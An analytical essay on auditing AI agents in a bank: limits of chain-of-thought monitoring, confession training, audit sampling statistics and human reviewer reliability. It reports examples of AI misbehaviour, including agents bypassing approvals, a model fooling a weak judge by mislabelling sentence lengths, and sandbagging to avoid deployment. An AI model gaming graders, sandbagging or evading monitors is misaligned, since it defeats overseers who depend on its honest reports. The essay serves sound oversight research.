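Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning text to become reliable only when a model needs many consecutive steps to handle what the monitor is looking for. This is still a hypothesis. They tested harmless behaviour in models of at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

If they are right, the bank that takes on new clients with AI agents should trust the reasoning text to reveal some violations but not others. An agent that gets around a missing approval has to find the rule, notice that it blocks the task and look for another path. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents had written the rule in their reasoning before 89% of the judged violations of rules in internal documents. An agent that marks an applicant down because of their nationality may need no extra steps, and its reasoning could look sound. The bank would learn more about that risk by rerunning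 the application without the nationality. It would have to do so many times for each application, so this works better as an occasional test than as a check on every client.

Reasoning text may also be getting less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* collects what the leading developers have reported about their newest models. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that monitors learn less from its reasoning, and said the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than the company's past models, though its reasoning was still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns. The high scores from 2025 came from older models, so a deployer should not assume they still apply when setting a budget.

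### Training a model to confess

A developer can also try to make the requested report more honest. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. After finishing a task, the model writes a second output, called a confession, which lists what the task required and whether the answer met each requirement. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault does not reduce the task reward, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it gained by cheating and can earn the confession reward as well.

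A model able to fool whatever grades its work could also fool whatever grades its confession. Barak and colleagues accept that the confession judge, itself an AI model, will be fallible. If an honest attempt at a difficult coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, cheating earns more reward on average. But if a false denial would fool the confession judge half the time, an honest confession earns more than the denial as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated, and the judge has to verify one specific claim rather than search the whole answer for faults.

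The argument depends on the gap between those two chances. If the judge believed 95% of false denials, an honest confession could receive only slightly more reward than a lie, and training would only weakly encourage honesty. The case for confessions is therefore strongest when the violation is blatant and easy to demonstrate. Barak and colleagues similarly argue that the more egregious and intentional the misbehaviour, the easier it should be to give convincing evidence of it.

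One experiment tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, for example alternating between 12 and 18. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge got worse at noticing when answers broke the word limits. The same weak model judged the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This is good evidence for the argument, but the test was a favourable one, because anyone can check the number of words in a sentence once the confession points to it.

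Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after training, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed a requirement and less likely to say only that it was unsure. When it had not misbehaved, training changed little, because the model had seldom confessed wrongly before. Training therefore raised recall without an obvious increase in false positives.

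The results were worse on a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. After training, full admissions appeared to become less common. When Barak and colleagues read the confessions, they found that most of those that fell short were borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay under the threshold. A reviewer would still know where to look but would have to work out the motive.

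Barak and colleagues also describe two limits of confessions that matter to a deployer. First, models are more likely to fail to confess when they broke a requirement through confusion. A model that misread a rule will report, honestly but wrongly, that it complied, and the bank loses as much from a mistaken payment as from a deliberate one. Second, a confession has a rigid structure, so it may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas reasoning text sometimes does.

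One clear advantage of confessions over reasoning text is that they work even when the model writes no reasoning. That could matter more as models learn to do tasks without writing any. But only someone who can train the model can use the method. A customer who rents a model can ask for a confession, and it will be only as honest as the developer has trained the model to be.

### What an admission is worth, and what silence is worth

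Bayes' rule gives the probability that a task contains a violation, given what the model reported. In the running example, the base rate is 1%, recall is 60% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The probability is therefore 38% if the model admits a violation, which matches the earlier count, and about 0.4% if it reports none.

Chance of a violation after an admission = (0.60 × 0.01) ÷ (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0060 ÷ 0.0159 ≈ 38%

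Chance of a violation after silence = (0.40 × 0.01) ÷ (0.40 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0040 ÷ 0.9841 ≈ 0.4%

The model reports a violation after 60% of actual violations and 1% of clean tasks, so an admission multiplies the odds of a violation by 60. Silence is weaker evidence. The model is silent after 99% of clean tasks but also after 40% of violations, so its silence divides the odds by only about 2.5.

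At $10 a review, the deployer pays about $26 for each violation it confirms among the tasks the model reported. It would pay about $2,460 per violation among the tasks the model didn't report. Reviewing a random sample of all tasks would cost $1,000 per violation.

The next table varies only the share of violations that the model admits, and keeps the base rate and the false-positive rate at 1%. The lowest value is close to the share of clear explanations in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. The highest is what a developer might hope for from confession training.

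| Share of violations admitted | Chance of a violation after an admission | Chance of a violation after silence | Cost of finding one violation among silent tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 23% | 0.7% | $1,410 |
| 60% | 38% | 0.4% | $2,460 |
| 90% | 48% | 0.1% | $9,810 |

Admissions are worth following up in every row. Their value depends heavily on the false-positive rate, which the experiments on final reports do not measure. If the model wrongly reported 5% of clean tasks instead of 1%, only 11% of its admissions would be correct, and reviewing all 5,550 of them would cost more than the monthly budget.

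The deployer should therefore spend first on the tasks the model reports. In the original example, reviewing all of them would leave $34,100, enough to review 3,410 of the tasks the model did not report. If the deployer chose those at random, the reviews would turn up only about 14 more violations, a terrible return if the only aim is to catch violations. But the deployer needs some of these reviews to learn whether the model reports 30% of its violations or 90%, and to estimate the base rate from the reports if it wants to.

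Treating a model's silence as clearance is the more tempting mistake. Silence reduces the expected number of violations in 1,000 tasks from 10 to 4. A bank that would review a type of payment at a rate of 10 has little reason to stop at 4, especially when the evidence for the improvement comes from the system it is checking.

That average also hides the violations that models hardly ever report. Suppose 1% of decisions about clients are biased and the model admits only 5% of those. When the model reports nothing, the chance of bias is still 0.96%, so the deployer has learned almost nothing. The deployer should spend a disproportionate share of its reviews of tasks with no reported violation on work of this kind, where the violation lies in a judgement rather than in a step the agent had to plan. It should also repeat some of these reviews after every model update and whenever it changes how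 often it audits, since either change could affect what the model reports.

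## How many cases must people read to bound a failure rate?

A deployer that reviews tasks the model did not report will often find nothing wrong. That result means almost nothing after three reviews but is quite reassuring after 3,000, and financial auditors have long had a formula for the numbers in between.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the agents break a rule in a share p of their tasks. A random task is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random tasks are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, 59 random tasks would all be clean only 4.8% of the time. A deployer that reads 59 random tasks and finds them all clean can therefore rule out a rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence.

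To get the bound for any other sample size, set the probability of a clean sample to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "3/n" rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 patients without complications. A surgeon who has had no complications in 100 operations may still have a complication rate of up to 3%.

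The result is a 95% upper bound. The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate were exactly at the bound, 5% of samples would contain no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the deployer knew beforehand.

Bounding the rate at 5% takes 59 clean reviews, or $590 at the invented price of $10 each. Bounding it at 1% takes 299, or $2,990. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 29,956 for a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would cost the invented deployer $299,560, about six times its monthly budget. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many reviews. If the deployer spent its whole budget on 5,000 random reviews and every one was clean, the bound would be 0.06%, so the month's 100,000 tasks could still include up to about 60 violations.

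The number of tasks in the month hardly affects how many reviews are needed. A deployer with 10 million tasks needs the same 299 clean reviews as one with 100,000. The total matters more when the sample is a large share of it, and 29,956 reviews would cover 30% of the invented month. Because reviewers never read the same task twice, about 25,900 clean reviews would be enough to rule out ten or more violations in that month, though they would still cost $259,000.

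The invented agents break a rule in 1% of tasks, so a random sample of 59 tasks has a 55% chance of containing no violations, while a sample of 299 has only a 5% chance. A sample with a violation or two is still usable, but the bound on the failure rate is higher, and the deployer needs more reviews to bring it back down.

| Violations found | Reviews to bound the rate at 5% | At 1% | At 1 in 10,000 |
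|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 63,000 |

For a fixed sample of 300 tasks, McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.0% with no violations, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two. Accepting a larger risk of error reduces the sample size needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same method to AI systems that control simulated robots. At 90% confidence, certifying a failure rate of at most 5% takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

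A deployer that expects some violations should review enough cases to allow for them. If it can tolerate a rate of 5% and expects 2%, it needs 181 reviews and can pass with up to four violations. The closer the expected rate is to the tolerable one, the larger the sample has to be, and when the two are equal, no sample size will reliably give a pass. The invented deployer's rate is at least 1%, so it could never count on a sample to show that the rate is lower.

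*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the bound as a cautious estimate of the rate may backfire when the number goes into later calculations. Suppose reviewers have read 299 clean tasks of one type and 59 of another, giving bounds of 1% and 5%. A manager who treated these bounds as estimates would expect five times as many violations from the second type and might pay for safeguards it doesn't need, when the only known difference between the types is how many transcripts people have read.

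The paper favors starting from what the deployer already knows, such as the failure rate for similar agents, and updating that with the sample. It cautions against default starting assumptions that are meant to add no information, because they can disagree with each other. After 299 clean reviews, two standard defaults give average failure rate estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%. That twofold gap matters when the deployer is deciding how much money to set aside for losses.

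### How auditors of accounts use the same numbers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, an auditor testing a company's controls first chooses a tolerable rate. This is the highest rate of departures from a procedure, such as payments without the required approval, that would leave the auditor's view of the control unchanged. In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor samples 60 items. If the sample contains no departures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

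The example does not cover the case of exactly one departure. By the arithmetic, one departure in 60 items is already too many, because it puts the 95% bound at 7.7%. The standard leaves such cases to professional judgement.

Large audit firms work with samples of this size or smaller. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six of them in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015). The firms' settings imply samples of 22 to 59 items for a test of controls, usually on the assumption that no departures will turn up. The sample of 22 comes from a tolerable departure rate of 10% and 90% confidence, but a 10% rate would probably be far too high for someone checking whether an AI agent leaks client data.

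Auditors can live with small samples because the sample is only part of their evidence. PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides the risk of approving accounts that contain a serious error into parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to serious error before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls fail to prevent or detect the error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures miss it. Auditors often write the relationship as a product:

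Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

AS 2315 splits detection risk again, into the risk that the auditor's other tests miss the error and the risk that the sample does.

For example, a deployer's managers might accept a 5% risk of overlooking a violation rate of 1% or more. They assume that the agents would reach that rate without any controls, so inherent risk is 100%. They believe that the automated monitor has a 50% chance of missing such a rate, and that a monthly check of customer complaints has a 30% chance. Under the model, the sample's risk of missing it can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. That requires only 110 clean reviews instead of 299, which saves $1,890.

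Multiplying the percentages is only correct if the checks fail independently. If the monitor fails every time the complaints check does, there is a 30% chance that both fail. The sample's own chance of failing can then be at most about 17%, so the deployer needs 179 reviews. Checks that rely on the same evidence, such as a monitor that reads the model's reasoning text and a self-report that repeats it, are likely to fail together, so their percentages should not be multiplied.

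A deployer also needs evidence that its monitor works before it can justify the smaller sample. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor needs evidence from tests of the controls to assess control risk below the maximum. OpenAI said in March that it could not yet confidently measure how many real violations its monitor missed on open-ended traffic. A deployer that can't measure this should set control risk at or near 100%, which brings the sample back towards 299 cases.

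Reading more cases reduces what auditors call sampling risk, the chance that the sample differs from the whole. It does not reduce nonsampling risk, which includes an auditor examining an error and failing to recognise it. If reviewers miss violations, every bound in this section is too low.

### Choosing tasks by the harm they could do

So far every task has had the same chance of selection, and a wrongly formatted report has counted the same as a payment to a fraudster. That is a problem if the deployer cares more about the payment. Auditors faced the same problem with small and large invoices. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, from the National Academies Press, traces their solution to Kenneth Stringer of Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented it to statisticians in 1963.

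Stringer's method, now called monetary-unit sampling, picks dollars instead of invoices. An auditor lists the invoices with a running total of their amounts, starts at a random dollar and takes, say, every 10,000th dollar after it. The auditor then examines each invoice that contains a chosen dollar. An invoice for $5,000 has a 50% chance of being picked, one for $50 has a 0.5% chance, and one for $10,000 or more is certain to be picked. Christensen and colleagues found that this was the dominant statistical method at the large firms for checking account balances.

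An AI deployer would naturally replace the invoice amount with the most harm a task could do. Suppose the hypothetical deployer sorts its 100,000 tasks into three groups and selects one task for every $10,000 of possible harm.

| Most harm one task could do | Tasks | Total possible harm | Chance of selection | Tasks reviewed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 | 90,000 | $900,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
| $1,000 | 9,900 | $9,900,000 | 10% | 990 |
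| $100,000 | 100 | $10,000,000 | 100% | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | $20,800,000 | | 1,180 |

The reviews cost $11,800 and cover all 100 of the most dangerous tasks. A simple random sample of 1,180 tasks would include, on average, about one of them. If reviewers find no violations, the rule of three, applied to dollars, gives 95% confidence that the tasks that broke a rule could have done no more than about $30,000 of harm in total, which is three times the gap between selected dollars. If a random sample of the same size also found no violations, the upper bound would be about 250 violations, which could include the 100 most dangerous tasks.

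This approach gives less information about small violations. Reviewers read only 90 of the 90,000 cheapest tasks, so even if none of those 90 contains a violation, the violation rate in that group could be 3%. A deployer that wants to know how often its agents break any rule should pay for a separate random sample, or weight the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

Monetary-unit sampling assumes that an item's error can't exceed its recorded amount. That is reasonable for an invoice that may have been overstated, but much less safe for an agent's task. A request to tidy a spreadsheet looks like a $10 task, but if the agent holds a password that lets it delete the client database, it could do far more than $10 of damage. The deployer should score each task by what the agent has permission to do and give every task some minimum score, because sampling can never select an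 item recorded at zero, and auditors have to examine such items separately.

Some items are too important to sample. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and to sample only the rest. All six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed require or encourage their auditors to pick out each item larger than the total error they could tolerate. Similarly, the bank that uses AI agents to take on clients might review every approval above a set credit limit. It could then divide the remaining tasks into groups of similar tasks, by type of work or by what the model reported, and sample each group, which can reduce the number of reviews needed.

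### Why random samples seldom stop a rare act

Suppose once in the month an agent does something catastrophic, such as sending the bank's client records to a stranger, in a task that looks ordinary on every list. If reviewers pick tasks at random, their chance of reading that one equals the share of tasks they read, so reading 1% of tasks gives them a 1% chance. Spending its entire budget this way would give the hypothetical deployer a 5% chance. For a 50% chance, it would have to read half of all the tasks, at a cost of $500,000.

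If the agents commit k such acts independently, the chance that a 1% sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^k. That chance is 9.6% for 10 acts, 50% for 69 and 95% for 299. We also needed 299 clean reviews earlier to bound a rate at 1%, because in both cases 299 is the number of tries needed for a 1% chance to come up at least once with 95% probability.

Even when a sample includes one of the acts, most of the damage may already be done. If the agents repeat an act until someone notices, reviewers who read a 1% sample will miss an average of 99 instances before they read one.

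Finding one failure is enough only if it warns of harm that can still be prevented. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that auditors question AI researchers, much as in an oral exam, to find out whether anyone still understands the work that AI systems did for them. If a quarter of the projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which triggers closer scrutiny. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues accept that at low failure rates auditors have to rely on signs of risk rather than random selection. Their main concern is a gradual, widespread loss of understanding, and one failed audit is a useful warning of that. But when a bank discovers that a client database has leaked, it is too late to prevent the harm.

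Random samples measure common failures much better than rare ones. If reviewers read 5,000 random tasks and find 50 violations, the true rate probably lies between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Reading 500 tasks costs only $5,000, and if reviewers find five violations, the range is about 0.3% to 2.3%, which may be enough to decide against giving the agents more work. Errors in company accounts tend to be common enough to measure this way. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a set of audits in which the median error rate was 2.4% for money owed by customers and 15.4% for inventory, although the researchers had chosen accounts with many errors. At the 2.4% rate, a sample of 100 would contain about two errors on average.

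A clean result is weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. Kaur calculates how strongly 520 clean tests, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, favour one failure rate over another twice as high. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, the clean tests favour the lower one by about 14 to 1. If they are 0.05% and 0.1%, the odds are only about 1.3 to 1, so someone who already suspected the higher rate should hardly change their mind.

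For rare harms, Kaur recommends a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones, because simply running a larger test soon becomes unaffordable. Suppose an expert attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If it fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 test prompts without a failure, assuming a safe model fails on 0.05% of prompts and an unsafe one on 0.1%. The attack success rates are illustrative, and a real attacker would have to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe. Still, the comparison gives a possible reason why a deployer might stop paying for random reviews well before the budget runs out.

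### Clusters, missing records and repeated tests

If the deployer samples tasks individually at random from the whole month, the bound on the month's average failure rate holds even when violations cluster in one customer's tasks. But a low average can hide a high failure rate for that customer. Suppose one customer accounts for 100 of the 100,000 tasks, and the agent breaks a rule in all of those and in no others. The overall rate is 0.1%, so the deployer could truthfully report a rate below 1%, and a random sample of 299 tasks has only a 26% chance of including any of that customer's tasks.

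The bound comes out too low when reviewers save time by reading several tasks from each customer. Tasks from the same customer resemble each other, so reviewers learn less from ten tasks from one customer than from ten tasks from ten customers. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per customer and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten tasks from each of 30 customers and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 reviews then count as about 158 independent ones, and if reviewers find no failures, the bound is about 1.9% instead of 1%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when clustering is substantial.

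The deployer also has to be clear about what it is counting. Kaur's example is the published safety report for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers gave it 328 harmful prompts. For four of the prompts, they judged a response too harmful, a rate of about 1.2%. But they had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't include the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users. A deployer can similarly count an agent's work in steps, tasks or customers, and a bound on the failure rate for one doesn't apply to the others.

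Tasks that leave no record cause a bigger problem. PCAOB notes that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Suppose 6,000 of the invented deployer's tasks never reach its logs, which matches the smaller of the two gaps that outside researchers estimated for agents on OpenAI's strongest models. If 299 reviews of the other 94,000 are clean, the recorded tasks contain at most about 940 violations, but the unrecorded tasks could contain up to 6,000 more. The bound for the month is therefore 6.9%, and reading more of the recorded tasks could never bring it below 6%. A transcript that goes missing after it is selected for review is similarly suspect, and auditors ordinarily count an item they can't check as a departure from the rules.

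Another way to get a falsely low bound is to keep testing until the result is good. Two of the firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues said that auditors who find a departure can double the sample and accept the control if they find no more. Doubling the sample once, when the first 59 tasks contain a single violation, raises the risk of accepting a true failure rate of 5% only from 4.8% to 5.6%. Retesting without limit raises the risk much more. If a deployer with a true rate of 5% reads 59 new tasks every month and counts only the samples with no violations, it has a 45% chance of getting at least one such sample within a year.

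*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) handles repeated testing with a bound that holds simultaneously at every point in the test. A tester can recalculate it after each task and stop as soon as it is low enough. The paper uses it to bound the probability that the next task will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, rather than the violation rate.

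The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that an unread task contains a new kind of violation is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks read. Suppose 5,000 reviews turn up 50 violations of 12 kinds, four of which appear only once. The estimate is 4 in 5,000, or 0.08%, so about 76 of the 95,000 unread tasks would contain a new kind of violation. On records of real coding agents, Li and colleagues' method gave bounds that were lower than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated looks. People still have to decide which failures count as the same kind. For example, an engineer might group deleting the wrong file with deleting the wrong database, while the bank might count them separately.

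All of these methods describe only the system that produced the sample. Suppose the deployer updates its model after 20 days of a 30-day month, and the violation rate jumps from zero to 3%. If reviewers read 200 tasks, all from before the update, they would find no violations and calculate an upper bound of 1.5%, but that bound would apply only to the old model. The PCAOB says that auditors should ideally sample from the entire period they are auditing. If reviewers spread 300 reviews evenly over the month, about 100 would come after the update and include about three violations. Sorting the violations by date would suggest that the update caused them.

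Reviewers have to start the count again after each agent update. A new 1% bound takes at least 299 reviews, or $2,990. A deployer that updates its agents weekly would spend almost a quarter of the hypothetical budget on these reviews, even if reviewers found no failures.

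## How reliable are the human reviewers?

The sample sizes so far depend on reviewers recognising every violation they read. If they recognise only 70%, a random review finds a violation with probability 0.7p, where p is the true rate. Replacing p with 0.7p in the sample-size formula raises the number of clean reviews required by about 43%.

| Reviewers' recall | Clean reviews to bound the rate at 1% | Cost | Clean reviews to bound it at 1 in 10,000 | Cost |
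|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 299 | $2,990 | 29,956 | $299,560 |
| 70% | 427 | $4,270 | 42,795 | $427,950 |
| 40% | 748 | $7,480 | 74,892 | $748,920 |

Reviewers can also mistake a clean task for a violation. Suppose they do this with 1% of clean tasks and still recognise 70% of violations. In a random sample of 5,000 tasks, they would report about 35 of the 50 real violations and about 50 false ones, which suggests a rate of 1.7% when the true rate is 1%. A deployer that knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

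True rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate) = (1.69% − 1%) ÷ (70% − 1%) = 1%

If the deployer wrongly put the false-positive rate at 0.5%, the formula would give 1.7%, leaving the estimate uncorrected. Having a second person check the 85 reported cases is safer and costs $850. Missed violations are harder to find, because nobody knows which of the other 4,915 tasks to reread.

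### Disagreement about what counts

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three reviewers sorted 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package, into those that are safe, need approval or should be blocked. The actions were chosen to include many hard cases. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually considered moderate.

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

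Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much reviewers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two reviewers each flag 10% of tasks at random, they agree on 82% of tasks, mostly because both pass the same ones. If two real reviewers flag at the same rate but agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two reviewers.

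A language model played all three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on strict compliance. The 0.52 therefore shows how much an attitude to risk can change the labels, not how often human reviewers disagree. The cautious persona called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, so a count of risky actions would be 80 or 38 depending on the reviewer.

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports much closer agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 among experts who had detailed guidelines and training for marking the harmful steps in agents' work. The labelling took over 200 hours, which would cost over $12,000 at $60 an hour. The cases differed from the 125 actions, so the guidelines may not fully explain the closer agreement. But a deployer whose reviewers disagree about what its rules mean should probably rewrite the rules before paying for a larger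 sample.

Close agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right, because two people who skip the same part of every transcript will both miss any problems in it.

### Rare violations are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them.

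Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among radiologists doing their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening queue, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

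The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than how rare the cases were. The clinical figure is still more useful to a deployer, because the planted cases were mixed with real ones without notice, at about the same 1% base rate as in the hypothetical deployment. The table's 70% recall is based on that figure, though reading a transcript is a different task from searching an image.

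*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they did not become reliably worse at telling a target from a distractor. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average may be inflated.

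This suggests that reviewers' recall will differ between the two groups of tasks in the invented deployment. Violations occur in 38% of the tasks where the model admitted one, so reviewers will readily flag them. Only 0.4% of the tasks with no report contain a violation, so reviewers may dismiss a doubtful case there that they would have flagged in the first group. The deployer should measure recall separately for each group.

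Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If this is right, breaks and variety may help more than asking reviewers to be less hesitant.

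### How closely people check coding agents

Many software developers already review agents' work, and they accept much of it unchanged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code in early 2025. Project maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, and merged 54.9% of those without modification. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports no reviewer feedback or reviewer changes in 79.1% of 364 accepted pull requests from several agents.

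Neither figure proves that reviewers were careless. A reviewer who reads a good change closely and accepts it leaves no record of that reading, and Watanabe and colleagues found that 58.5% of accepted human-written changes were also unmodified.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful, since 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. A bank should therefore not assume that staff who carefully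 check an agent's final report have also checked what the agent did to produce it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone is weak evidence of how reliable they are, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. So Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

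Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users may well do better. But at a recall of 13.6%, bounding a violation rate at 1% would take 2,202 reviews that find no violations, or $22,020 at $10 each. People also added little to the automated check, stopping only six commands that it allowed, which would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

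A $10 review takes much longer than clicking "approve" in the middle of a job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave people more time. Each of 36 programmers used an agent on six tasks, two of which produced code with a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). When they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a deployer can't identify bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

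The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes per task when they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so longer reviews would not necessarily have caught the missed defects. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

### Suggestions from a machine

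Reviewers often see a machine's verdict before they form their own, and they may accept it even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the AI rating was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%.

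An AI's failure to raise an alarm can also mislead reviewers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience judge 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (recall) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, though, the readers cleared more cases with the AI than without it.

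A self-report with no admission is also a missing alarm. The invented deployer can afford to review 3,410 silent tasks, which contain about 14 violations. Reviewers with 71% recall would find about ten of them, and reviewers with 39% recall about five. The deployer can reduce this risk at almost no cost by hiding the model's report until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. It should also hide any score from an automated monitor until then.

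Experience may protect reviewers in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when the AI reported a false finding. The share for very experienced readers didn't change. The study had few readers and cases, so it is weak evidence against the two mammography experiments, in which AI also misled experienced readers.

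### A reviewer who tires

If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can make the whole system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this for an automated guard that scores each of the 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of cases they have already handled, and C, the number they can handle before tiring:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

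A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each case until it reaches 20% at the 65th case, where it stays. If the guard sends all 125 actions, the reviewer handles almost half of them at 20% reliability.

Sending the reviewer more cases improves safety at first, because the reviewer sees dangerous actions that the guard would have allowed. Past a certain point, most of the added cases are harmless, and each one makes the reviewer less alert to the dangerous ones that follow.

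| Cases before the reviewer tires | Share of actions sent at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
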